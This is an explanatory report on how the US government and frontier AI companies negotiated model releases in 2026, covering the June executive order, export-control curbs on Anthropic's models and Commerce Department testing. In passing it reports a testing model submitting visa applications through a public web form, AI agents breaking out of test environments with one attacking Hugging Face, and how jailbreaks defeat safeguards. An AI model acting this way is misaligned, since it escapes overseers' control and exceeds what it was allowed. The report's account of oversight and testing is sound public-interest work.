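# How the US government and frontier AI companies negotiate model releases, and the Commerce Department's part in AI oversight

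## Who decides when a frontier AI model is released

In the United States, the company that builds an AI model decides when to release it. No federal statute requires a developer to get approval first, even for frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general capability when they are built. President Donald Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a government review of some frontier models before release, but the review is voluntary, and the order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing, as the law firm HSF Kramer noted in *License to model* (2026). Trump had little choice about the disclaimer, because compulsory clearance would have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress. An analysis at the law and policy site Just Security predicts that the courts would quickly have stopped any attempt without either.

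Even so, government intervention changed two launches that same month. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and barred it from giving foreign nationals access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone worldwide. Two weeks later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that it would offer a preview of its GPT-5.6 model only to a handful of partners the government had approved. *Anthropic moves toward deal with U.S. to lift curbs on AI models*, a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, called Lutnick's letter the most significant US intervention so far in an AI venture's operations.

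The two cases had different legal footings. Lutnick used export controls against Anthropic, whereas OpenAI agreed to a request while saying it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From laissez faire to licensing* (2026). Critics, including the Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, call the result de facto licensing because companies wait for government approval that no law requires. The administration maintains that its framework is voluntary. Outsiders have trouble judging which description is right, partly because the White House finished the framework in August but did not publish it. In mid-October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covers.

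### What counts as a release

"Release" can refer to several different steps. A developer's own staff use a model first, and selected partners may get it next. The developer can then sell access through a chat product or a programming interface while keeping the model on servers it controls. A developer can also publish the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so that anyone can download and modify it. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* uses "open-weight" in this sense.

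The last step differs from the others because it can't be reversed. Anthropic could comply with Lutnick's letter by cutting off access, but if it had published the model's weights, it could not have recalled the copies on other people's machines. On 16 June, four days after the letter, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its GLM-5.2 model. The NIST page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* records that the Commerce Department's testers assessed the model afterwards. American officials have no control over when such a model is released.

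Internal use is the step most easily overlooked, but a model can act on the outside world before any outsider has access to it. In October Anthropic told the State Department that one of its testing models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and 19 in August. A department official said that staff had processed none of them and that the model had compromised no agency systems, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. The review under the June order comes later. It gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer passes it to other "trusted partners", the organisations that receive it ahead of the general public, so it does little about internal use.

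The government and a company can also negotiate the terms of a release. These include who gets access, when they get it, what safeguards the model has, and what tests it should go through first. Access depended on nationality in Lutnick's letter and on a list of approved partners in the GPT-5.6 preview. The usual compromise on timing is a staged release, which begins with a limited group and widens later. These terms can substitute for one another. For example, Anthropic planned to give Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 without some of the safeguards, to a smaller set of institutions for cybersecurity work.

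### Measuring a model and restricting it

The Commerce Department matters to release decisions because it can evaluate a model and, under some conditions, restrict it. Separate offices handle evaluation and restriction.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's laboratory for measurement and technical standards. NIST has assigned CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A bad result has no legal effect by itself. NIST has also given CAISI a promotional role, guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

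The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which lets Commerce require licences for exports of sensitive technology. In AI, export licensing has mostly applied to chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then. Models were a gap in these controls, because in May 2025 BIS rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have created a control category for model weights, as an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog explains. Lutnick's letter a year later therefore probably rested on a different legal theory.

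Commerce Secretary Lutnick oversees both offices. He can read CAISI's findings and impose a licence requirement, and the negotiations with Anthropic went through him. But testing and licensing are separate functions. A CAISI test does not give a company permission for anything, and the Secretary can impose a licence requirement without a published test.

Several bodies outside Commerce have a part as well. Most of their tasks come from the June order, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out agency by agency:

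- The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), a White House office under Sean Cairncross, took a leading part in pre-release review.
- The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, under Michael Kratsios, helps to design the testing process and the voluntary framework.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence agency, leads the classified benchmarking that determines which models the framework covers.
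- The Treasury leads a clearinghouse for information on AI-related software vulnerabilities and threats.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues binding security directives to civilian federal agencies and extends cyber tools to states and critical infrastructure.

### From the 2023 order to CAISI

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, had earlier used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute on industrial mobilisation, to make developers of the largest models report to the Commerce Department. They had to describe their training runs, explain how they protected the model weights and share their safety test results. The requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Once a company had filed its reports, it could release a model whenever it liked.

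The Biden administration also set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST in 2023, and in 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after their public release. Trump rescinded Biden's order, including its reporting duty, on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The institute survived, and the administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. Lutnick presented the change as a break with his predecessors. The department's announcement, reproduced in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, criticized years of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and said such standards would no longer limit innovators.

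After the name change, CAISI continued to evaluate frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* points out, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 assessments. It still had no permanent legal standing then, and Congress had passed none of the bills that some lawmakers had drafted to provide it. The office changed its name again in the autumn of 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". It is still better known as CAISI.

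The events of June 2026 look rather strange given this history. Biden's order required reports but didn't delay any launches. The administration that revoked it argued that excessive rules slow innovation, yet ended up influencing launches directly, through what Axios' *AI+ Government* described that month as case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

### Why cyber capability changed the administration's position

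The shift began in April 2026, when Anthropic chose to release its Claude Mythos model only to a limited group of companies and institutions. Anthropic said it did so because Mythos was too good at finding vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that let an outsider do things the owner never intended.

This skill can help defenders repair software flaws or help attackers exploit them. Defenders need to find the flaws first, and repairs take time because somebody has to write the fix and every user has to install it. This is the case for giving a strong model to the owners of important software some weeks before the public gets it. The June order follows the same reasoning. Its trusted partners receive early access in order to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

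Cyber risk was also easier for this administration to accept than other AI risks. The Congressional Research Service sees federal policy shifting from AI safety, meaning encoding human values in models, towards AI security, meaning protection from threats such as cyberattacks. A model's ability to find vulnerabilities falls under security. The warning also came from a developer with a commercial interest in selling the model, which made it harder to dismiss as a pretext for regulation.

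The White House still hesitated. In early May it was reported to be considering a mandatory pre-release review, prompted by Mythos. Later that month it invited AI executives to watch Trump sign an order, then called off the signing. Trump said on 21 May that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead (remarks reproduced in the newsletter binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). On 2 June he signed a nearly identical order (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026).

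Concern about what the models could do explains both the June letter and the pressure on OpenAI two weeks later. A rival explanation is that the administration was retaliating against Anthropic, which the Defense Department had declared a supply-chain risk in March after a dispute over the limits the company wanted on military uses of its models. That feud may well have influenced the letter, but it can't explain the pressure on OpenAI.

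The concern about Fable 5 was jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or arranging requests so that a model does something its safeguards should make it refuse. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters around them, but the underlying ability usually remains in the model, where a jailbreak can reach it. Fable 5 was a Mythos-class model with guardrails meant to contain its cyber skills. If users could get around the guardrails, the public would in effect have the capability that Anthropic had withheld in April. Anthropic's position was that no developer can yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. If that is right, regulators and developers have to decide how much resistance is enough, and no statute or published rule set that standard.

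### The White House takes a larger part

During the summer, AI agents from several companies broke out of their test environments, and one of OpenAI's attacked the AI platform Hugging Face (CNA, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*). On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on model controls and audits, and Trump signed the order on terminology the same day (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). Trump then put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, with 120 days to make recommendations (TechRadar, *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*). By 9 October the task force was telling AI companies that they must report and remedy security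 incidents, but it named no penalty for failing to do so.

CAISI has meanwhile moved closer to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials were to move there and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage CAISI six months earlier, while a White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with Commerce. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff were reporting informally to a White House office. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that some critics fear political pressure on CAISI's findings, while others think closeness to the President could bring it prominence and money. Both accounts of the shift towards the White House depend on anonymous sources, but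 they agree that it was happening. CAISI has had no permanent director since the last one resigned, which left it poorly placed to resist.

Lutnick still takes part in the discussions. He, Cairncross and Kratsios discussed pre-release testing under the June order at the task force's meeting on 12 November, according to a Bloomberg account in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that on 3 December the Accord's signatories accepted deadlines for carrying it out, the first at the end of the year.

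### Main events, April to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic limits Claude Mythos to selected companies and institutions | Los Angeles Times |
| 5 May | Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let CAISI test models before release | Tom's Hardware |
| 21 May | Trump calls off the signing of an AI executive order | binarybreakaway |
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409, the June order | Lennett |
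| Early June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public | Los Angeles Times |
| 12 June | Lutnick's letter bars foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a licence; Anthropic disables both | Los Angeles Times |
| 26 June | OpenAI confirms that GPT-5.6 will go first to a limited, government-vetted group | RANE |
| Late June | Anthropic and the administration move closer to a deal on lifting the restrictions | Los Angeles Times |
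| 3 August | The White House says that the voluntary review framework is final, and does not publish it | Center for American Progress |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Arnold & Porter |
| Early October | Clayton takes charge of the Super Intelligence Force | TechRadar |
| 9 October | News breaks that the task force has declared incident reporting mandatory | Aydogan |
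| 12 October | The Information reports a plan to move three CAISI officials to the White House | CNA |
| 3 November | Democrats win majorities in the House and the Senate | Lau and colleagues |
| 12 November | Lutnick, Cairncross and Kratsios discuss pre-release testing at a task force meeting | Shorouk News |
| 3 December | Accord signatories agree to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027 | CNA |

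## How the Commerce Department tests models before release

CAISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees to share it. Under its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, the office also planned to work with its British counterpart, now the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), to suggest safety improvements to both companies. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the testing or cover every frontier developer.

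On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with three more companies, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two earlier agreements. A spokesperson described them as "ongoing" and said they reflected updated memoranda of understanding, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, attributes the changes to directives from Lutnick and to America's AI Action Plan, the administration's policy programme of July 2025.

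The announcements allow only a rough comparison of the 2024 and 2026 terms. Both provide for access to models before and after release. In 2024 the office talked about making the companies' models safer. The 2026 announcement still mentions product improvements, but it puts more weight on national security and on how American AI compares with foreign AI. It also provides for evaluators from other agencies and for testing in classified settings. The basic exchange of early access for expert feedback seems to have continued under the new administration.

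### What the agreements leave open

NIST's announcement gives no minimum time between handing over a model and launching it, no length of access, and no deadline for CAISI's findings. It mentions no duty on CAISI to publish or on the company to fix what the testers find, and no power to delay or block a launch. It calls any product improvements "voluntary". The agreements themselves may cover some of these points, such as timing. A blocking power would be very surprising, because Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that no federal agency or AI company is legally obliged to listen to CAISI.

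Timing probably matters most in practice. If a company delivers a model a few days before launch, CAISI can run its prepared tests but has little time to investigate odd results. The company then has even less time to fix a fault without delaying the launch. An agreement that guarantees access but not enough time for testing could therefore lead to very different evaluations of two equally capable models.

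Later in May the Commerce Department removed the section of its website that described the three new agreements. Transformer reports that the department gave no explanation. The text survives in the copy NIST sent by email. The agreements seem to have continued, since Reuters still counted all five companies as cooperating in June.

That report, The Straits Times' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*, also identified Meta as the main gap in coverage. Meta had launched its Muse Spark model in April but was not taking part in the testing, although Tom's Hardware had concluded in May that every major American frontier lab was. The New York Times reported on 23 June, citing four people familiar with the request, that the administration was pressing Meta by email to submit its models for voluntary review. Meta told Reuters that it was working through the details and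 hoped to sign soon.

No signed agreement with Meta or Amazon had been announced by early December. Meta signed the White House Accord, but that doesn't show that it gives CAISI unreleased models.

### From handover to findings

Developers frequently give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, because refusals make it hard to measure what the model can do. If a model refuses to write code that exploits a software flaw, the tester can't tell whether it is unable to write the code or has only been trained to refuse, in which case a jailbreak might still elicit it.

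To test how well a model's safeguards work, CAISI needs the version that customers will use, rather than one with the safeguards removed, and people who are good at attacking it. A reassuring result on one version is little evidence about the other. A weak model may be harmless even if its safeguards are poor, and a very capable model with good safeguards may become dangerous as soon as somebody finds a way around them.

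CAISI then tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Evaluators from elsewhere in the government may join, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), an interagency group of experts that CAISI convenes. Outside expertise matters because a NIST chemist can check whether a model's answer is correct, but may not know whether it would solve a problem that has held up weapons makers. That knowledge may be classified, which is presumably one reason the agreements allow for classified testing.

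Classification makes it harder for CAISI to report its findings to the developer, because the engineers who could fix a weakness may lack the clearance to read about it in full. The June order addresses a similar problem in the NSA's classified benchmarking by letting the agency's director decide when to share assessments with developers. Under CAISI's agreements, the company can use the findings to improve its product, and the government learns from them what the latest models can do.

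Testing can continue after release, because earlier results can go out of date as users find new jailbreaks and developers change their models and filters. CAISI usually has to wait until release to test open-weight models from abroad, because their developers have no agreement with it.

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models. NIST didn't break the figure down by company or say whether several rounds on one model count separately. The office therefore had a good deal of practice, but the figure isn't enough to determine what share of American frontier models it tested before launch, or how thoroughly.

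### What a test can measure

CAISI publishes little of its test material, but a chemistry benchmark called DualChem gives some idea of how such a test works. CAISI developed it with Scale AI, which produces data and evaluations for AI developers. Scale released it in the autumn of 2026, after CAISI had changed its name to CAISSI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it is the first benchmark from a partnership announced in February 2025.

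DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests, which are fairly easy for a model to recognise. DualChem uses realistic questions whose answers could serve a good or a bad purpose. Someone asking how to synthesise a protein, for example, might be making a useful material or a dangerous one. The researchers wanted to estimate "uplift", how much a model adds to what a novice could already do.

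Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. The models also differed considerably from the experts in judging how serious a question's dual-use risk was. They usually answered questions even when they recognised that the questions might be dual-use. The researchers found no tendency for models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, although they had expected one.

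The refusal result seems more worrying than the accuracy scores. Developers could reasonably want a model to answer many dual-use questions, since most people who ask them are probably chemists and students, but they would want it to weigh the risk against the benefit, which the models weren't doing. The accuracy scores are harder to interpret because a model that answers two-thirds of the questions correctly might help a novice a great deal or mislead them on the other third, and a written test can't show which. Measuring uplift properly would require comparing how well people do real tasks with and without the model.

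Scale kept the questions private so that developers couldn't train their models on them, deliberately or by accident. Max Fenkell, its head of policy, argued that models learn to do well on widely circulated tests, which makes the scores unreliable. NIST started a testbed programme in July that also uses data developers can't see. But outside researchers can't check private questions for errors, so they have to trust the testers more.

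AI agents, which carry out long sequences of actions with little supervision, are harder to test than models that answer questions. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher joining the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press in a report carried by La Nación that there is no standard process yet for testing how safely agents act in the real world, even on simple jobs. In his example, a test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight will pass it even if it made a huge mistake along the way, so the tester has to examine every step.

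CAISI has also started to work on the problem of agents that escape their operators' control. In October, CAISI, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. According to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, developers should watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that they have contained the agent before it resumes work, and notify the government. CAISI drew partly on its own experience of testing frontier models securely. The advice also applies to CAISI's own work, since a government tester who runs a capable agent without its usual safeguards needs a test environment that the agent can't leave.

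### The halt on publication

Before June 2026, much of CAISI's influence came from its public findings, especially those on Chinese models. It published research on serious security vulnerabilities in the open-weight models of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and compared leading Chinese models with American ones. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, praised this work for helping businesses avoid unsafe systems. The work also slanted the public record, because CAISI could study DeepSeek's models and publish what it liked, but it got unreleased American models through agreements with companies that could stop cooperating.

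On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies put the June order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over which office would review the most powerful models and how much the public would see.

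Senator Ted Budd objected on 30 June in a letter that his office published with *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He supported the NSA's role in testing but argued that published findings help other researchers and the firms that build models and benchmarks. He asked for publication "to the extent possible". Although CAISI is part of Lutnick's department, he addressed the letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, the two White House officials, evidently because he thought the decision was theirs.

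There is a reasonable case for keeping some results secret. Publishing a detailed account of a jailbreak that still works would help attackers, and a foreign government might use precise measurements of a model's cyber skills to decide which model to steal. But these risks don't justify withholding everything, because CAISI could describe a flaw once the developer has fixed it, or release its methods and a general conclusion without the dangerous details.

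In November the Associated Press reported that the office had still not resumed publishing its research. But CAISI's assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the DualChem results and the October guidance all came out after the Journal's report, so the halt was not complete. Outsiders have the most trouble finding results on American models, which are the ones subject to release negotiations.

Developers can fill some of this gap in their system cards, the documents they publish alongside a model to describe its abilities, risks and testing. But Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the UK's AISI and none discovered by CAISI. CAISI may still have found some, since a company may leave out findings that are classified or that it considers sensitive. The halt applied to CAISI's own reports, so it doesn't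 readily explain why the companies' cards credit AISI but not CAISI. Readers of these cards can't tell whether CAISI's work led to any changes in the models.

### Money, staff and leadership

Part of the difference between the two institutes is money. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the rest is one year's share of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years. Transformer estimates that AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. The Associated Press, counting only the $10 million appropriation, put CAISI's budget at about an eighth of AISI's. Both ratios imply a British budget between $80 million and $90 million.

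Transformer reports that many people consider CAISI's technical talent among the strongest in Washington, and names Paul Christiano, who formerly led model alignment work at OpenAI, as the office's head of AI safety. But a small staff can run only so many tests at once, and five companies now have agreements with the office. Britain's AISI also has better connections within its own government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Like CAISI, it has no direct regulatory powers, so legal authority alone can't explain why its findings appear in the system cards and CAISI's don't.

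In April 2026 the administration removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the Washington Post reported that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic equity to take the job.

A director who recently worked for one of the companies he will be testing has a potential conflict of interest, and giving up shares doesn't remove every loyalty. But a general objection to hiring from AI companies doesn't explain the removal well, since Christiano came from OpenAI. The administration's dispute with Anthropic, then at its height, probably mattered more, and Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's antipathy towards the company. The episode may also make recruitment harder. The people who best understand frontier models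 have mostly worked at the companies that build them, and they now have reason to wonder whether they could lose a government job if a former employer's political standing changes.

Chris Fall replaced Burns and was director when CAISI announced the May agreements. He resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Raman was still doing both jobs in November.

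CAISI has no statutory basis, which makes these problems worse. An administration can reorganise it, narrow its duties or halt its publications without going to Congress. A bill in the House would give it legal standing and somewhat more money. Its place in Commerce is also a problem, because the department exists mainly to promote economic growth. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to another department for this reason. It is hard to say how much these pressures have affected the technical work. Transformer's two sources say that CAISI has continued its testing and research as before. The clearest signs of interference are in who leads the office and what it may publish.

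### Why companies take part

CAISI appeals to developers mainly because it can bring in people with access to classified information about foreign hackers or weapons programmes. A company can hire excellent security researchers, but it can't buy that access. With CAISI's help, it may learn about a dangerous ability in its model before its customers or enemies do.

The agreements also offered companies a simpler relationship with the government. Lutnick designated CAISI as industry's primary point of contact for testing commercial AI systems, which should have spared developers from negotiating separately with every interested agency. By the autumn this helped less than had seemed likely in May, because the companies were also dealing with the NSA, ONCD and the Super Intelligence Force.

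A developer can cite a government evaluation as evidence that it took reasonable care, which could help reassure a worried customer or defend the company in court after an accident. The evidence is much stronger if the developer can show what the testers examined and how the company responded. Developers also have a political reason to join, as the pressure on Meta shows. Once five large developers had accepted testing, a company that declined would have had to explain itself to an administration that had just restricted Anthropic's models.

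Sharing models with the government also carries considerable risks. The Congressional Research Service, analyzing the review under the June order, warns participating companies to expect detailed questions about their models' design, training data and results from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model. It also notes that federal systems holding sensitive model details could become targets. CAISI's testing raises the same concerns, perhaps more sharply, because a copy without safeguards is the version a thief would most want. CAISI is also part of a department that can restrict exports, so a developer that volunteers a model may be giving the government evidence for restricting its export.

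OpenAI evidently thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. By August it had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Its motives may be mixed, since a well-funded technical office would probably be more predictable to deal with than a changing group of White House officials.

Companies can also use private evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, have promoted independent evaluation firms, and the Accord's signatories are to hire external auditors. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asks what role this leaves for government testing. One answer is that government testers have access to classified information. Their independence is a less convincing answer for now. The Associated Press notes that a company can limit a private evaluator's access or stop using it, but CAISI also depends on the company's consent.

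### Why a result doesn't settle a release

CAISI has no published pass mark for its tests. If it finds that a new model correctly answers two-thirds of a set of dangerous chemistry questions, someone still has to decide whether that is too many. The decision depends partly on facts outside the test, such as whether rival models can already do the same thing. It also depends on the alternatives to a full public launch, such as adding filters or restricting the model to chemists the developer has vetted.

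American car safety rules connect testing to decisions much more closely than CAISI's work does. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards that manufacturers must meet. CAISI runs tests, but it has no binding standard to test against and currently publishes little about American frontier models. The AI Action Plan tells regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI systems. That could eventually give CAISI's findings some legal weight, but only through another agency's powers.

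Transformer concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the June restrictions on Anthropic's models, and that CAISI was only peripherally involved in those restrictions and in the delay to GPT-5.6. It reports that CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model only days before the company took it offline. Officials had reportedly briefed Fall on the model's technical capabilities, and he later held technical meetings with Anthropic and the administration. Officials well outside CAISI argued over whether the Commerce Department should restrict Anthropic's models.

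## The June 2026 executive order and the August review framework

Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives most of the work of reviewing new models to agencies outside the Commerce Department. It describes the procedure in one short section and leaves the details to a framework that the agencies had to design within 60 days. They met the 1 August deadline, but the White House has kept the framework secret, so the order is still the best official evidence of how a review works.

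### The review procedure

The order lets a company ask the government whether a model is a "covered frontier model", even before the model is finished. The answer depends entirely on the model's cyber capabilities, such as finding software flaws. A model that could help someone make a chemical weapon but was mediocre at hacking wouldn't qualify.

The NSA determines whether a model is covered using a classified benchmark, a set of tests whose content and pass mark are secret. The order sets no score and only instructs the agencies to find the threshold at which a model should count as covered. It has the NSA's director make "such a determination" after consulting other officials. This could mean choosing the threshold or deciding that a particular model has crossed it, and the director probably does both.

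Capability tests can catch dangerous models that the computing threshold in Biden's order could miss. As De Mooy (2026) explains in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, developers can make a model much more capable after the main training run with techniques that need little computing power. But a company can calculate its computing operations before it starts training. Under the June order, it may not find out whether its model is covered until the NSA has tested it, after the company has already paid for training.

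If the model is covered, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. Those partners may get the model well before the public does. For example, a company that wants banks to have a model on 1 October could give it to the government on 1 September. The banks might then need several weeks to repair the flaws the model finds in their systems. The order sets no limit on that stage, so the public could get the model much more than a month after the government does.

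The order also has no provision for testers who need more time or discover something alarming on the 29th day. As written, it gives them no way to hold the model back, because the deadline depends on the company's own release plan. It does give companies some protection by making the government's access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider risk (the danger that a government employee leaks or steals the model), and to limits on how agencies may use it.

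The company and the government choose the trusted partners together. Early access is meant to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Another part of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might receive covered models. But there are no eligibility criteria, and no rule for when the company wants a partner that the government doesn't.

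### What the disclaimer protects

The section on model review ends by stating that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what the section itself authorises, and does not guarantee that companies will stay free to release what they like.

The disclaimer applies only to its own section. A later section preserves agencies' existing legal authority, including Commerce's power over exports. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a company couldn't sue to hold the administration to the disclaimer.

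The letter that Lutnick sent Anthropic ten days later relied on export controls, which the order left alone, so it is hard to see which of the order's terms he broke. The Center for American Progress calls the administration's actions a stark contradiction of the order, and they did contradict its tone. A developer that felt reassured by the disclaimer in early June had overestimated how much it covered.

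### How 90 days became 30

The signed terms were much weaker than those officials had been discussing a month earlier. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), citing the New York Times, reported on 5 May that the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting all new AI models before release. A working group of officials and technology executives would have designed the process. The week before, White House officials had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the early plans.

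On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, went further in public, describing a process in which companies would release models after "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then wrote in a rare post on X that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". The Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026) took her post as a sign that an FDA-style approval system was unlikely.

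Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) notes that the administration reportedly considered mandatory reviews and dropped the idea. By 21 May, the day Trump was due to sign, the draft made reviews voluntary. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces that draft in full. It already contained the disclaimer, word for word, and gave the government up to 90 days with a model.

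Companies had asked for something closer to 14 days, although the evidence is thin. It comes from PixelMind AI's *Trump's AI Executive Order Lands Thursday With a 90-Day Pre-Release Window*, a summary of an Axios story that gives the wrong date for the planned signing. The summary names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that wanted the shorter period. Both had indicated support for voluntary vetting, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026), so they may well have accepted the review while objecting to its length.

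Developers would have reason to object to a 90-day wait, because competitors could overtake a product before it launched. Lawfare cites Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, who pointed to a recent three-month period in which companies released six models.

Trump called off the signing a few hours before it was due to happen. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order, which he didn't identify, and that he feared losing the lead over China. The fuller explanations come from unnamed sources. According to Gizmodo, Politico reported that David Sacks had taken the industry's concerns to Trump the night before. Sacks had been the White House's AI "czar" until March, when he left to co-chair the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. He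 reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that reviews could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system might one day become mandatory.

Fortune names Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg as leaders of the same last-minute push. Politico also reports a less flattering explanation, that the chief executives couldn't attend the ceremony and planned to send junior colleagues. Trump's public remarks fit the argument attributed to Sacks fairly closely, which makes that account more believable, though the guest list may also have annoyed Trump.

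Trump's longtime ally Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders had written to him asking for the order and for more government oversight of frontier models. Inside the administration, Wiles, Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent together revived the order despite Sacks's initial resistance, according to sources cited in WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*.

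Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) gives Sacks more credit. Its sources say he secured the 30-day window, kept the framework voluntary while others pushed to make it mandatory, and limited it to advanced models. He and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, also pushed for the language against licensing. The two accounts are compatible, since Wiles's side got an order that Sacks had made milder.

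Some of this can be checked by comparing the draft with the signed text. The window did shrink from 90 days to 30, but the May draft was already voluntary, limited to covered frontier models, and explicit in disclaiming licensing. Sacks may have won those points before the draft leaked, or fought off a late attempt to reverse them. Either way, the public record shows only one major concession between 21 May and 2 June.

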